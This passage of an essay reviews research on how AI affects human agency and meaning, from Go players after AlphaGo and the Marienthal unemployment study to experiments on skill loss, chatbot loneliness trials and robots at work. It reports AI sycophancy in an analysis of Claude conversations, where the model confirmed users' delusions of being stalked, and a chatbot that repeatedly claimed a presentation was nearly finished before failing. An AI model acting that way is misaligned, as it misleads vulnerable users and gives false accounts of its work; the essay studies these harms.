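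In Go, professionals played better after machines overtook them. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, a superhuman program called KataGo chose the move it rated best, then estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the human's. A human move as good as KataGo's scored 100, and one that left the player's chance of winning three percentage points lower scored 97.

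The scores barely rose for 66 years, then climbed sharply after 2016 and 2017, when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and other superhuman programs became available. The researchers also identified the first novel move in each game, meaning the first to produce a sequence that no earlier game in the records contained. Players began to make these moves earlier. Before the programs arrived, novel moves scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by about 1.1 points and other moves by about 0.6, which almost closed the gap.

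Players might simply have memorised what the programs did, so Shin and colleagues tested for this in several ways:

- They excluded the 40% or so of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at later moves. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence nobody had played before, so there was nothing to memorise, but moves 21 to 50 had improved too.
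- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred move. These were also better than before.
- They added 600,000 simulated AI moves to the historical record, so that a move copied from a program would be less likely to count as new. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

Memorising therefore can't explain all of the improvement. But the study has no comparison group of professionals who never had access to the programs, and Shin and colleagues leave open whether novelty caused the better play. The study also used KataGo to rate the play, so players who picked up a machine-like style may have scored well partly because of that style.

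These results suggest that people don't always become less capable when machines surpass them. But a Go professional can't use the program during a game, so it helps her only if she learns from it. An office worker who can paste in an AI's answer has much less reason to learn.

### Why Lee Sedol retired

Just after his defeat in 2016, Lee said that AlphaGo had made him question human creativity and realise that he must study Go more. Three years later he retired at 36. He explained that even if he became the best player in the world, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). Another reason, according to Gizmodo, was his dispute with the Korea Baduk Association, which regulates the professional game, over its use of membership fees.

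Lee had coped with losing to people, which suggests that he cared about more than being number one. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* describes a final in 2001 in which he won two games against Lee Chang-ho, lost the next three and cried bitterly. Two years later he beat the same opponent, and he says he had never laughed so much since he took up Go. He could work towards beating a human rival, but he saw no prospect of ever catching up with the machine.

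Lee Sedol had also thought of Go as an art. In The Decoder's *Former Go champion Lee Sedol still seems to be struggling with AI*, he says that losing to AI meant "my entire world was collapsing". According to Asia Business Daily, he told the New York Times in 2024 that people used to be in awe of creativity and originality, and that much of this had vanished since AI appeared. This is a loss of meaning as well as hurt pride. If a player values his moves as expressions of himself, a program that calculates better ones may change his view of what he was doing all along.

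Most professionals carried on after the same event, and many played better than ever. Whether a machine's superiority spoils an activity seems to depend on what the person wanted from it. Someone who wants to be first, or to create what nobody else could, may lose nearly everything they valued in it, while someone who plays for the contest or for company loses little.

### The unemployed of Marienthal

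Players who lost to machines could still earn a living from the game. The people of Marienthal, a textile village near Vienna, lost their livelihoods when its factory closed in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. According to Marcus, in *Austria*, the Social Democratic leader Otto Bauer suggested studying the village to find out whether long unemployment made workers apathetic or revolutionary.

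In *Marienthal* (1933), Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel describe what their team found in the village of that name, mostly in the winter and spring of 1931–32. The village had 1,486 inhabitants, and the researchers compiled a file on each of its 478 families. They recorded 62 life histories, asked 80 people to account for a day hour by hour, and went through library loans and club membership lists. Everyone on the team was expected to help the villagers as well as observe them. The team distributed clothes, arranged free medical consultations and taught women to draw sewing patterns, and learned about people's lives in the process. They also hid at a window with a watch and timed people walking down the main street.

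The men had plenty of free time and did very little with it. Of 100 men, 88 did not carry a watch, and nearly two-thirds of those walking down the street stopped at least twice. One man wrote of his late morning only that "in the meantime midday comes around". Loans from the workers' library fell by 49% in two years, although it had stopped charging borrowers and had recently added more books.

People in Marienthal lost interest in politics too. Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper fell by 60%, although the unemployed could buy it very cheaply, and the party lost a third of its members. More than nine in ten people still voted, but voting was compulsory. As in the councillor's town, elections continued while people took less and less part in public life.

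The best-known result is that 23% of families were unbroken, meaning they still had plans and looked for work; 70% were resigned, running orderly homes but expecting nothing; and 7% were broken, having sunk into despair or apathy. These figures are uncertain because the researchers classified only 100 families in detail, mostly the neediest. They found 16 unbroken, 48 resigned and 36 broken. They judged that the 36 were all the broken families in the village, which gives the 7%, and estimated that the remaining families were split between unbroken and resigned in the same one-to-three ratio. About forty years later, Lazarsfeld admitted that the team had developed its categories by intuition and probably never had a good sampling method. Sixty people, most of them young, had also left before the study, and they may have been the most energetic.

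There is still some reason to trust the general picture. Migrant Knowledge (2020) notes that many of the researchers were committed socialists. They might have been glad to find a revolutionary spirit, but they reported resignation.

Two of their cases were families of four with the same income for their size and the same number of rooms. In one, the father had led the factory's works council and still held a political post, and people kept coming to him for advice. He found the situation bearable and had plans for his son. The other father had always been ambitious and sure of his ability. He had sent 130 job applications and received no replies, and he now spent half the day in bed to save on breakfast and heating. Still being needed may explain why the first man coped better, though two cases can't prove it.

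The experience of the village's women suggests the same thing on a larger scale. Many had lost factory jobs too, but they had homes to run, and Jahoda and colleagues called them "merely unpaid, not really unemployed". They walked faster than the men, and only about one in six stopped twice or more. But housework didn't fully replace the factory. One woman said she had enjoyed her factory job, although it was harder, because she wasn't stuck in one place all the time.

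Nearly all the families in the village went on looking after their children. Only the apathetic ones, about 5% of the total, neglected theirs. The man who stayed in bed said he could bear everything if only the children could be spared. So people can go on caring for their families after their work is no longer needed. But most of these parents still lost their plans, their hopes and even their interest in reading.

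### Retirement

Retired people also lose their paid work, and they mostly do well. *Retirement as risk or relief?* (Hansson, Berg and colleagues, 2025) followed 5,913 Swedes who were aged 60 to 66 in 2015, surveying them every year until 2023, when 3,160 still took part. The study divided retirement into three steps: drawing a pension, thinking of oneself as retired, and stopping work altogether. Life satisfaction rose by 0.04 standard deviations with each step, a small gain of about 0.12 for someone who took all three. Quality of life, measured on a scale that includes the statement "I feel that my life has meaning", rose slightly more.

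People gained less from retiring if they had liked their jobs or had little say over when they retired. Among those who retired at 69, depressive symptoms increased and quality of life fell for people who had been very satisfied with their work or were forced to stop. But only 6% of the sample had no choice at all.

People who were already unemployed in 2015 were about 0.6 standard deviations less satisfied with their lives than people with jobs, a difference about five times as large as the average gain from retiring. But Hansson and colleagues didn't set out to measure the effect of unemployment, and the unemployed were also in much worse health, which may have led some of them to lose their jobs.

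Satisfaction may not be the same as purpose. Best and Hill (2020), in *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, surveyed 558 people in Hawaii and found that the fully retired had a weaker sense of purpose than people who were working or partly retired, with no difference between those last two groups. The comparison doesn't prove that retirement caused the gap, but it is consistent with a life becoming more pleasant and less meaningful at the same time. In *Technological Change in the Retirement Transition*, a retired nurse says she finds it odd not to be a nurse any more, while another participant, who had disliked the job, felt no such loss.

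### Why the same loss hurts some people more

Income is the obvious difference between a Swedish pensioner and a weaver in Marienthal. One fairly typical family there ate meat once a week, as horse goulash. Jahoda and colleagues found that a family's power to resist was connected with its income. But poverty doesn't explain why people stopped borrowing free books, and it didn't make everyone think only about food. Some families grew carnations and tulips on plots that could have yielded 160 pounds of potatoes. They told the researchers that one also needs something for the soul.

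Choice also matters, as the Swedish results suggest, and so does status. People think a pensioner has earned her rest, while a man of forty whose job applications go unanswered is reminded every week that nobody wants to hire him. Status doesn't protect all pensioners, though, since one interviewee in *Technological Change in the Retirement Transition* felt "JUST retired".

Social ties are harder to separate from the rest. The people of Marienthal still had families and neighbours, but the factory had been the centre of their social life, and the theatre club and nursery school declined or closed along with it. A pensioner also loses her colleagues, but she can join a choir that other people keep going. *Older Canadians’ Identity and Well-Being in Retirement* suggests that staying engaged, contributing and belonging may matter as much in retirement as money and health.

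Age also matters, because pensioners have already had the working life that the young people of Marienthal could no longer expect. When the researchers held an essay competition about the future, with a pair of new trousers as the prize, only fifteen young people entered. A seventeen-year-old tailor's apprentice planned his career in detail. An unemployed man of twenty-five wrote about the collapse of capitalism and had no plans of his own. A twelve-year-old boy wanted to be a pilot, a submarine captain and an Indian chief, but feared it would be hard to find a job.

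Lazarsfeld later thought that idleness itself caused much of the harm of unemployment. He praised American work relief in the 1930s, which gave the unemployed something to do as well as money. He also suspected that Hitler's movement had gained support by putting unemployed men in barracks and keeping them busy with paramilitary training. People who badly want to be needed may accept a role in a harmful movement if it offers them one.

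An AI-centred future could provide some of what Marienthal lacked. Governments could share out the income, and unemployment might carry little shame if nobody had a job. Choice would be much harder to provide, because people can choose to retire only if they could have kept working.

### Losing every field at once

People in all these cases could hope to be useful somewhere else. Aristocrats went into business, and a Go player who gave up competing could teach or take up another profession. A weaver could emigrate, as sixty people from Marienthal did, or hope that someone would restart the looms. Retired people can volunteer or look after grandchildren. If AI displaced people from every field at once, machines would already be better than them at anything else they turned to.

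The rest of society also still needed people's work. The Austrian government that paid relief to Marienthal, for example, depended on millions of workers elsewhere. No group in these cases depended entirely on beings that did not need human work.

Companionship is another difference. The families in Marienthal had lost their work but still had reasons to turn to one another, because machines weren't already providing the help that neighbours could give. One unemployed man wrote in his diary that "people are good when times are bad" after the woman next door offered to bring his children a bowl of soup.

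## Experiments on motivation, persistence and companionship

The people of Marienthal lost so much at once that it is hard to say which loss did the most harm. But if researchers randomly assign people to use AI or do without it, any later difference between the groups probably comes from the AI. Several recent experiments have tested the agency claim this way on a small scale, checking whether people who have had help from AI give up sooner, learn less or become lonelier.

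### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. Christian had already argued that true care leaves people able to do without it where possible. The experiments test whether ordinary AI help does the same.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. Just over half of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. It already had the solution to each problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem and were not penalised for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

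The second experiment repeated this with 667 people and an improved design. The third had 201 participants and used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. In all three, people did better while they had the AI and worse than the control group once it was gone. The table shows the results for the final three problems and excludes people who failed basic checks. The figures in brackets are effect sizes, the gap between the groups in standard deviations.

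| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group, control group | Skipped: AI group, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57%, 74% (0.45) | 20%, 11% (0.27) |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71%, 77% (0.20) | 10%, 7% (0.10) |
| Reading | 168 | 76%, 89% (0.42) | 8%, 1% (0.42) |

The first result probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. This excluded 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, because people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. The AI group therefore kept more people who were bad at fractions.

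The second experiment fixed this problem by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The control group also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions they had already seen, and lost it when the other group lost the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank to about one correct answer for every six people, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. So there is good evidence that people perform worse just after losing AI help, but weaker evidence that they give up more easily.

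How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers. This subgroup later solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for answers may have been less keen on fractions from the start. The earlier test doesn't rule this out, because its problems were so easy that hardly anyone skipped them.

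Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. After just seeing problems solved in seconds, they may feel that working unaided takes too long, and if they never struggle with a problem, they don't find out what they can do. A simpler explanation for the wrong answers is that people who copied solutions had practised less. That would still be a drawback of using AI, but a much less alarming one, since they could make up for it by practising.

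The results are closer to the enfeeblement that Stuart Russell feared than to gradual disempowerment, though the paper presents them as evidence for the latter. Gradual disempowerment could happen even to people who had kept all their skills.

### Less interest in the next task

Wu and colleagues tested whether using AI makes people less motivated in the work they do afterwards. Fortune (2025) reports that in four experiments, published in *Scientific Reports*, they gave about 3,500 people office tasks such as writing a Facebook post, an email or a performance review of a subordinate. Some people used ChatGPT for the first task and did a second without it, while others never used it.

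According to Dataconomy (2025), people who used ChatGPT on a first task did better work, writing more engaging posts, longer reports and warmer emails. On the next task, which they did without it, they did no better than others and in some cases slightly worse. Fortune reports that their intrinsic motivation, meaning interest in the work for its own sake, fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%.

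Dataconomy also reports that people felt more in control when they went back to working alone. This matters for the agency claim because it suggests that work done with AI felt less like their own. But they also enjoyed working alone less. A critic can use both findings to argue that people lose some control when they use AI and some enjoyment when they stop.

A defender of AI might reply that writing a performance review is boring, and that people only noticed once they had seen an easier way to do it. This objection has some merit, since the experiments would be more worrying if people had lost interest in work they loved. The experiments also measured how people felt about the very next task, and boredom that soon passes would do little harm.

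How much of the work a person does may matter more than whether she uses AI. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* reports that several ways of dividing creative work between people and AI can save time, but giving people a passive part in the early stages can lower their satisfaction and the quality of the result. Better writers may suffer more from being left out. This is roughly what Danaher and Nyholm's account of achievement would predict, since someone who only approves a machine's idea has contributed little to it.

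### Learning with help

People who already know how to do a job can lose interest in it and still keep the skill for a while, but beginners have to acquire the skill first. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied skill acquisition in 52 programmers learning Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. The research came from Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools and so had no obvious interest in finding that they hinder learning.

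Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the correct code for both tasks if asked. Both groups then took a quiz without AI, which tested whether they understood the ideas behind the library, could read code that used it and could find mistakes. The AI group scored 17% lower, an effect of 0.74 standard deviations. The Decoder reports average scores of about 50% and 65%, so the 17% seems to mean percentage points. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

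More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although InfoQ (2026) calls them mostly junior engineers. Experience evidently didn't prevent the treatment group from learning less. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them without help.

The researchers also watched recordings of the participants' screens and identified six ways of using the assistant. Three of them went with good quiz scores:

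- Some people asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves. They averaged 65%.
- Others asked for code and an explanation of it together, and averaged 68%.
- A third group had the assistant write the code and then asked questions until they understood it. They averaged 86%.

People who delegated everything finished fastest, in under 20 minutes, but averaged only 39%. Those who began with questions and gradually handed over the work scored 35%. People who repeatedly had the assistant find and fix their errors scored lowest, at 24%, and were also the slowest.

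These figures are only suggestive, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and about four people on average chose each way. A few curious programmers could have produced the 86%. But the figures fit the results of Liu and colleagues, where participants who asked for hints did about as well as the control group.

Classroom experiments suggest that designers can reduce the harm. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Bastani and others in which high-school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did worse later without it. A tutoring version that supported students' own reasoning did less damage. They also cite an experiment by Barcaui in which undergraduates who used AI for coursework suffered a lasting loss, which makes it harder to explain the problem as a brief reaction to losing access to the AI.

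Shen and Tamkin tested the skills that programmers need to supervise AI. Someone who can't read code can't tell whether an agent has written it badly. The councillor has a similar problem. If she asks an AI model why closing the library saves so little, she may learn enough to challenge the council's agents, but if she asks it to write her speech, she may be unable to answer questions about it.

### Gains in motivation and confidence

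AI can also make people keener to learn. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, describes several studies that found this. Iranian students of English who had lessons with ChatGPT wrote more accurately and were more motivated than a control group. Chinese university students who used Duolingo and related AI tools for eight weeks also became more motivated. The tools apparently worked by making them feel more in control, less anxious and more confident that they could succeed. Two other programmes based on Duolingo, lasting 10 and 12 weeks, raised motivation too.

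These results are directly relevant to agency. A man who is too embarrassed to speak Spanish to a waiter may happily make mistakes in front of an AI. If he then goes to Madrid and orders his own dinner, the AI has enabled him to do something he couldn't do before.

*Generative AI an academic equalizer?* explains such gains with self-determination theory, which holds that people are more motivated when they can make their own choices and feel capable. An AI tutor can let a student decide what to do next and help her as soon as she gets stuck. The paper says experiments and quasi-experiments have found students more motivated by AI-assisted teaching than by conventional lessons. Quasi-experiments don't assign people at random. They may compare two existing classes, for example, one of which may have a better teacher.

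Two differences may explain why AI raised motivation in these studies but lowered it in the experiments by Wu and colleagues. The language students had support from AI throughout their course, while Wu's participants had just lost it. The students also wanted to learn a language, whereas Wu's participants had no such interest in reviewing an imaginary subordinate for an online experiment. AI could well make people more eager to do what they have chosen and less willing to do chores without it.

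Confidence is a less reliable sign of agency than skill. A student whose tutor corrects every sentence may believe she writes well until she sits an examination. The Iranian result is more reassuring because the students' accuracy improved as well as their motivation, provided that researchers tested them without ChatGPT. The language courses also lasted for weeks, whereas Liu's participants worked for about a quarter of an hour, so any novelty effect had more time to wear off in the courses.

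### Company for lonely people

Defenders of care have good reason to welcome chatbots that give people company they would otherwise lack. But people who use chatbots in place of friends and relatives may get less practice in Rousse's skills of care. Experiments have tested how chatbots affect loneliness more thoroughly than whether they replace human company.

The most encouraging evidence comes from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his co-authors. Participants talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week. They felt less lonely after each session, and on most days they were less lonely than a control group. They had also underestimated how much the chatbot would help, so some lonely people may avoid chatbots that would do them good.

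The control group also became less lonely during the week, which the researchers put down to the design of the study. They analysed only people who completed all seven days, and people who disliked talking to the chatbot may have dropped out. Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes De Freitas and his co-authors as claiming only that companions reduce "momentary feelings of loneliness", at least over a day and a week. Even brief relief is worth having, for example for an old man who feels better for an hour each evening.

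A longer trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had less encouraging results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use of it.

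The first version of the paper reported that people who used either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent at the end than people who typed. In the revised abstract, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects of the assigned conditions. They still report a correlation, with people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot each day ending the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who spent less.

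In *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues replied to the first version that this doesn't show harm, because lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. They imagine a participant, Jonny, whose loneliness score falls from the maximum of 32 to 22. He is much less lonely than he was, but he is still lonelier than most people and uses the chatbot a lot.

Jonny is a poor example because Fang and colleagues adjusted for each person's starting score, so his improvement would have counted in the chatbot's favour. But the objection does apply to someone whose life changed during the study. A woman whose partner left her in the second week might well have talked to ChatGPT more and ended the month lonelier, without the chatbot having caused either.

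Ophir and colleagues emphasise instead that participants as a whole were less lonely at the end. But everyone in the trial had a chatbot, so this benefit is no better supported than the claim of harm. Fang and colleagues admit that holidays or the season could explain the change, and in De Freitas's study the control group became less lonely without an AI companion. Fang's participants also spent slightly less time with other people by the end of the month, but ChatGPT may have had just as little to do with that. They used it for only five minutes a day on average, so the trial provides very little evidence about people who spend their evenings with a chatbot. Ophir and colleagues rightly add that a lack of clear evidence of harm doesn't make chatbots safe.

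### A stranger or a chatbot

The University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a later trial by its researchers with 296 first-term university students. Each day for two weeks, some students texted a randomly assigned first-term student, some texted a supportive chatbot, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal.

404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a person and about 2% among those who texted a chatbot. The chatbot group's drop was no larger than that of students who kept a journal. Both texting groups sent eight to ten messages a day, so the difference between them wasn't just due to how much they wrote. Ruo-Ning Li, the study's lead author, had thought the chatbot might help as much as a fellow student.

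Li accepts De Freitas's finding that people feel better straight after talking to a chatbot. Her results suggest that the relief doesn't add up to much over two weeks, at least for these students. The students used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a better one might have helped more. But it's unclear whether the chatbot's limited intelligence was the problem, since few of the human strangers were probably exceptionally good at conversation.

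The trial doesn't show why the strangers helped. A fellow student was also adjusting to a new place and might become a friend. If she was waiting for a reply, answering her was also a small act of care, which a chatbot doesn't need. Noddings would say the students had entered a caring relation in which each could respond to the other. But the benefit could equally have come from learning that somebody else was homesick.

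The result is fairly clear evidence that, for lonely students, a chatbot would be a poor substitute for being introduced to other students. An AI system could make those introductions, and would then meet Christian's standard by leaving people more able to care for each other.

The old man in the AI carer's charge is in a different position from students, who live among thousands of possible friends. He may be housebound and have outlived most of his. Without a chatbot, he might have no one to talk to, so a trial that gave everyone a willing partner can't show how he would fare. The trial also didn't directly test whether chatbots displace human contact. To test that, researchers would have to give chatbots to one group and not to another, then count each group's visits and telephone calls over a year or more.

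### Life with permanent access

Taking AI away shows how much people have come to depend on it, but most of them may never have to manage without it. An accountant who lost her spreadsheet would work slowly and badly for a week, but nobody concludes from this that spreadsheets have ruined accountancy. Liu's participants might likewise have done very well if they had kept the AI sidebar permanently.

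Liu and colleagues answer that some skills are steps towards others. A child who can't do fractions will struggle with algebra even if she always has a machine to do the fractions for her. This is a good reason to worry about schools, though their experiments were on people recruited through a website for research participants, who were presumably no longer learning fractions. The stronger reason to worry about adults is that they need enough ability of their own to judge the machines, as with moral skills.

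Permanent access to AI wouldn't help the daughter make peace with her father either, since only she can do that. If AI help made her less persistent in general, she might give up after the first awkward conversation. But reconciling with a father is very different from working on fractions, and these experiments don't test whether giving up on fractions leads people to give up on relationships.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, argues that existing methods can't establish whether AI is eroding people's ability to learn across a whole population. Companies' records show what people do with AI, but not whether they are becoming more capable without it. Experiments measure that more directly, but only in narrow groups and settings. Fan proposes combining the two. Volunteers would share their usage records and take regular tests without AI, while researchers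 varied whether the AI gave them answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of their work. The study could show whether any harm builds up over years or fades as people get used to the tools.

It would still do little to test the claim about meaning. Interest, boredom and loneliness are related to meaning, but people's interest in their work doesn't always match how much it matters. Most of these experiments also gave people tasks that nobody needed them to do. The researchers already had the answers to the fractions, and no colleague was waiting for the performance reviews. Because the participants' work was already unnecessary, those experiments couldn't show whether AI makes people feel superfluous.

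A better test would start with people whose help matters, such as food bank volunteers. Researchers could randomly choose which food banks get AI agents and follow the volunteers at all of them for several years. They could record whether volunteers the agents replaced found other people to help, and whether they still noticed when a neighbour was in trouble.

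## What usage records, interviews and surveys show

A trial like the food bank one would take years, and nobody has run one yet. Most evidence about AI in ordinary life comes from asking people about it or analysing what they type into it. This evidence covers real decisions, jobs and friendships, which experiments mostly leave out, but it is much worse than experiments at showing cause and effect.

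### Daily users in three countries

Between April and July 2025, Beacock, Xu and colleagues studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Singapore and Berlin for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026). Participants recorded short videos about three experiences with AI, then talked to researchers for about two hours at home or at work. Four people in each city also brought a friend or relative, so the researchers could compare their accounts. Google paid for the study and employs several of its authors.

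Most often, people said that AI had made them more capable. Beacock and colleagues sorted the gains into five kinds, with examples from people to whom they gave false names:

- Instrumental gains help people complete tasks. Liam photographed a broken door, and ChatGPT recognised a part he couldn't name.
- Cognitive gains help people think clearly. Lazar organised his ideas by discussing philosophy with AI.
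- Affective gains help people understand and manage their emotions. Angela said that AI calmed her enough to judge a situation properly.
- Relational gains help people deal with one another. Teddy, a salesman, had AI compare his personality profile with an interviewer's so that he could plan the conversation.
- Structural gains help people deal with institutions. Koh, whose son is autistic, learned enough to tell whether the clinicians were any good.

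People reported fewer structural gains than other kinds. Koh's gain is still impressive, because a parent who can question a clinician may change what happens to the child. The councillor would welcome a similar gain.

Other gains are harder to check. Rhonda, who runs a small business, said AI had taken her from fulfilling 60% of her potential to more than 80%. She had also relied on a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It told her several times that it had nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting, so she had to write the presentation herself. She kept using it, partly because she felt it had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. Beacock and colleagues repeatedly found that people put up with serious errors if they felt AI made them more capable overall.

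The people with the least stable lives reported the largest gains. Angela had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her family and friends. She credited AI with helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. She also said her best friend "used to be my ChatGPT". It isn't clear whether the chatbot filled a gap the friend had left or made it easier not to repair the friendship. Nathan, a teacher with plenty of friends, used AI for paperwork and did not feel it had changed his life.

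Many participants feared they were losing mental ability. Travis caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb". Valerie, who used the time AI saved her to take two-hour lunches with colleagues, worried about relying on it too much. People with such worries didn't plan to change how they used AI. Most participants were also very sceptical about AI's effects on society. Elsa, an actor and support worker in Germany, described feeling powerless and said of AI, "It's just going to happen."

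The study is good evidence of how enthusiastic users see themselves. Because the researchers recruited daily users, it offers little evidence about people who tried chatbots and gave up. It also offers little evidence about AI agents, which few people had in early 2025. Beacock and colleagues warn that some of the gains may be illusory, or short-term boosts that leave people less able to act later.

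### What people hand over to Claude

Records of conversations can show things that people wouldn't mention in an interview. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which has an interest in finding little harm. Another, Raymond Douglas, co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* and might be inclined to find more.

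Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions go against those values. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI model might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might pressure her into putting economic needs first when she doesn't really believe they should come first. Or it might misstate her view in a public comment she asks it to write.

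A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for each kind of distortion. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard for a four-level scale, because a rating of severe would count as agreeing with a human's rating of moderate.

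The table shows how often the researchers found severe potential for distortion, and how often a conversation contained signs that distortion had happened. The last column includes moderate cases. The rate of severe potential for actions comes from BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats*, and the rate for values comes from *Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World AI Usage*, an online summary.

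| What AI might distort | A severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) | 0.048% |
| Values | The person systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The person hands over many decisions and actions | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

In the worst conversations about beliefs, Claude told people they were right that relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. Claude rarely invented such beliefs outright. More often, people brought a suspicion, Claude agreed with it, and they built on its agreement. In conversations about values, people asked Claude whether a partner was manipulating them and accepted its judgment.

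The conversations about actions come closest to what Rousse feared would happen if people stopped finding their own words. Some people asked Claude what to say to someone they loved, apparently sent its message word for word, and came back for the next one. A few regretted it immediately, typically saying things like "it wasn't me".

These rates are averages over everything people do with Claude. About 40% of the conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any distortion. The figure was about 8% for conversations about relationships and lifestyle, so the danger is greatest in the part of life that the care reply relies on. The rates also count conversations rather than people. Someone who talked to Claude three times a day would have almost 1,100 conversations a year, so if severe distortion of beliefs occurred at random, she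 might encounter it about once a year. It probably isn't random, because it was more common when people were vulnerable. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

People seemed to like conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. Among the conversations users chose to rate, these got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than usual. This casts some doubt on the idea that customers will push companies towards AI that supports their agency. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may simply want to defer to someone, as patients often do with a good doctor. The share of rated conversations with such potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, although a change in who was giving ratings could explain that.

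The definition leaves out loss of influence, which worries critics most. Sharma and colleagues say that even a prisoner can be empowered within her situation, provided that she understands it and acts on her values. By that standard the councillor is doing well, since she knows exactly what the town's agents are doing, speaks her mind and votes as she thinks right. But the library still closes, so people could have no influence at all even if the rate were zero.

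Outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis, because only Anthropic holds the conversations. In a 2026 pilot, Anthropic ran analyses for researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR, and each analysis covered about 250,000 conversations. Outside researchers could pose the questions, but Anthropic paid for the work and its lawyers reviewed the set-up.

### Robots and the meaning of work

Chatbots are too new for long-term studies of their users, but industrial robots have been in factories for decades, and economists have enough data to ask whether they make work less meaningful. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) combines surveys of workers from 2010, 2015 and 2021 with figures on robots per 10,000 workers, across 14 industries in 20 European countries. It uses instrumental variables, a method that tries to isolate cause and effect by using only the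 growth in robots that an outside factor can explain.

Nikolova and colleagues estimate that doubling the number of robots per worker makes people rate their work 0.9% less meaningful and reduces their autonomy by 1%. These effects are tiny, but some industries could add many more robots. To catch up with carmakers, food and drink manufacturers would have to increase robotisation 7.5-fold, which the researchers calculate would reduce meaningfulness by 6.8% and autonomy by 7.5%. They seem to have multiplied the smaller estimates by 7.5, which assumes that later robots do as much harm as earlier ones.

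Only workers with repetitive tasks lost autonomy. Working with a computer, which Nikolova and colleagues interpret as controlling the machine, cancelled out this loss. This partly supports O'Neill and colleagues' view that tools are better for people than systems that decide for them. But meaningfulness fell by about the same amount whatever people's tasks and skills. Workers who kept control of their machines apparently still found their work a little less meaningful, so protecting people's agency may not be enough to protect meaning.

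A Finnish survey from 2018 suggests that variety matters too. *Job well robotized* analyses answers from 4,110 people, including 535 whose workplaces had robots. On average, people in workplaces with robots were less satisfied with the work itself. Both satisfaction and meaningfulness depended mostly on how varied people found their tasks. The data come from a single point in time, though, and firms may have bought robots for jobs that were already dull.

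These studies also miss the people whom robots affected most, because they surveyed workers who still had jobs. Brookings cites an estimate that one robot could displace 3.4 workers in six European countries, and the experience of Marienthal suggests that displaced workers lose much more than 1%. Findings about robots are also a poor guide to the effects of AI agents, which might replace managers as well as manual workers.

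### What people expect for others and report for themselves

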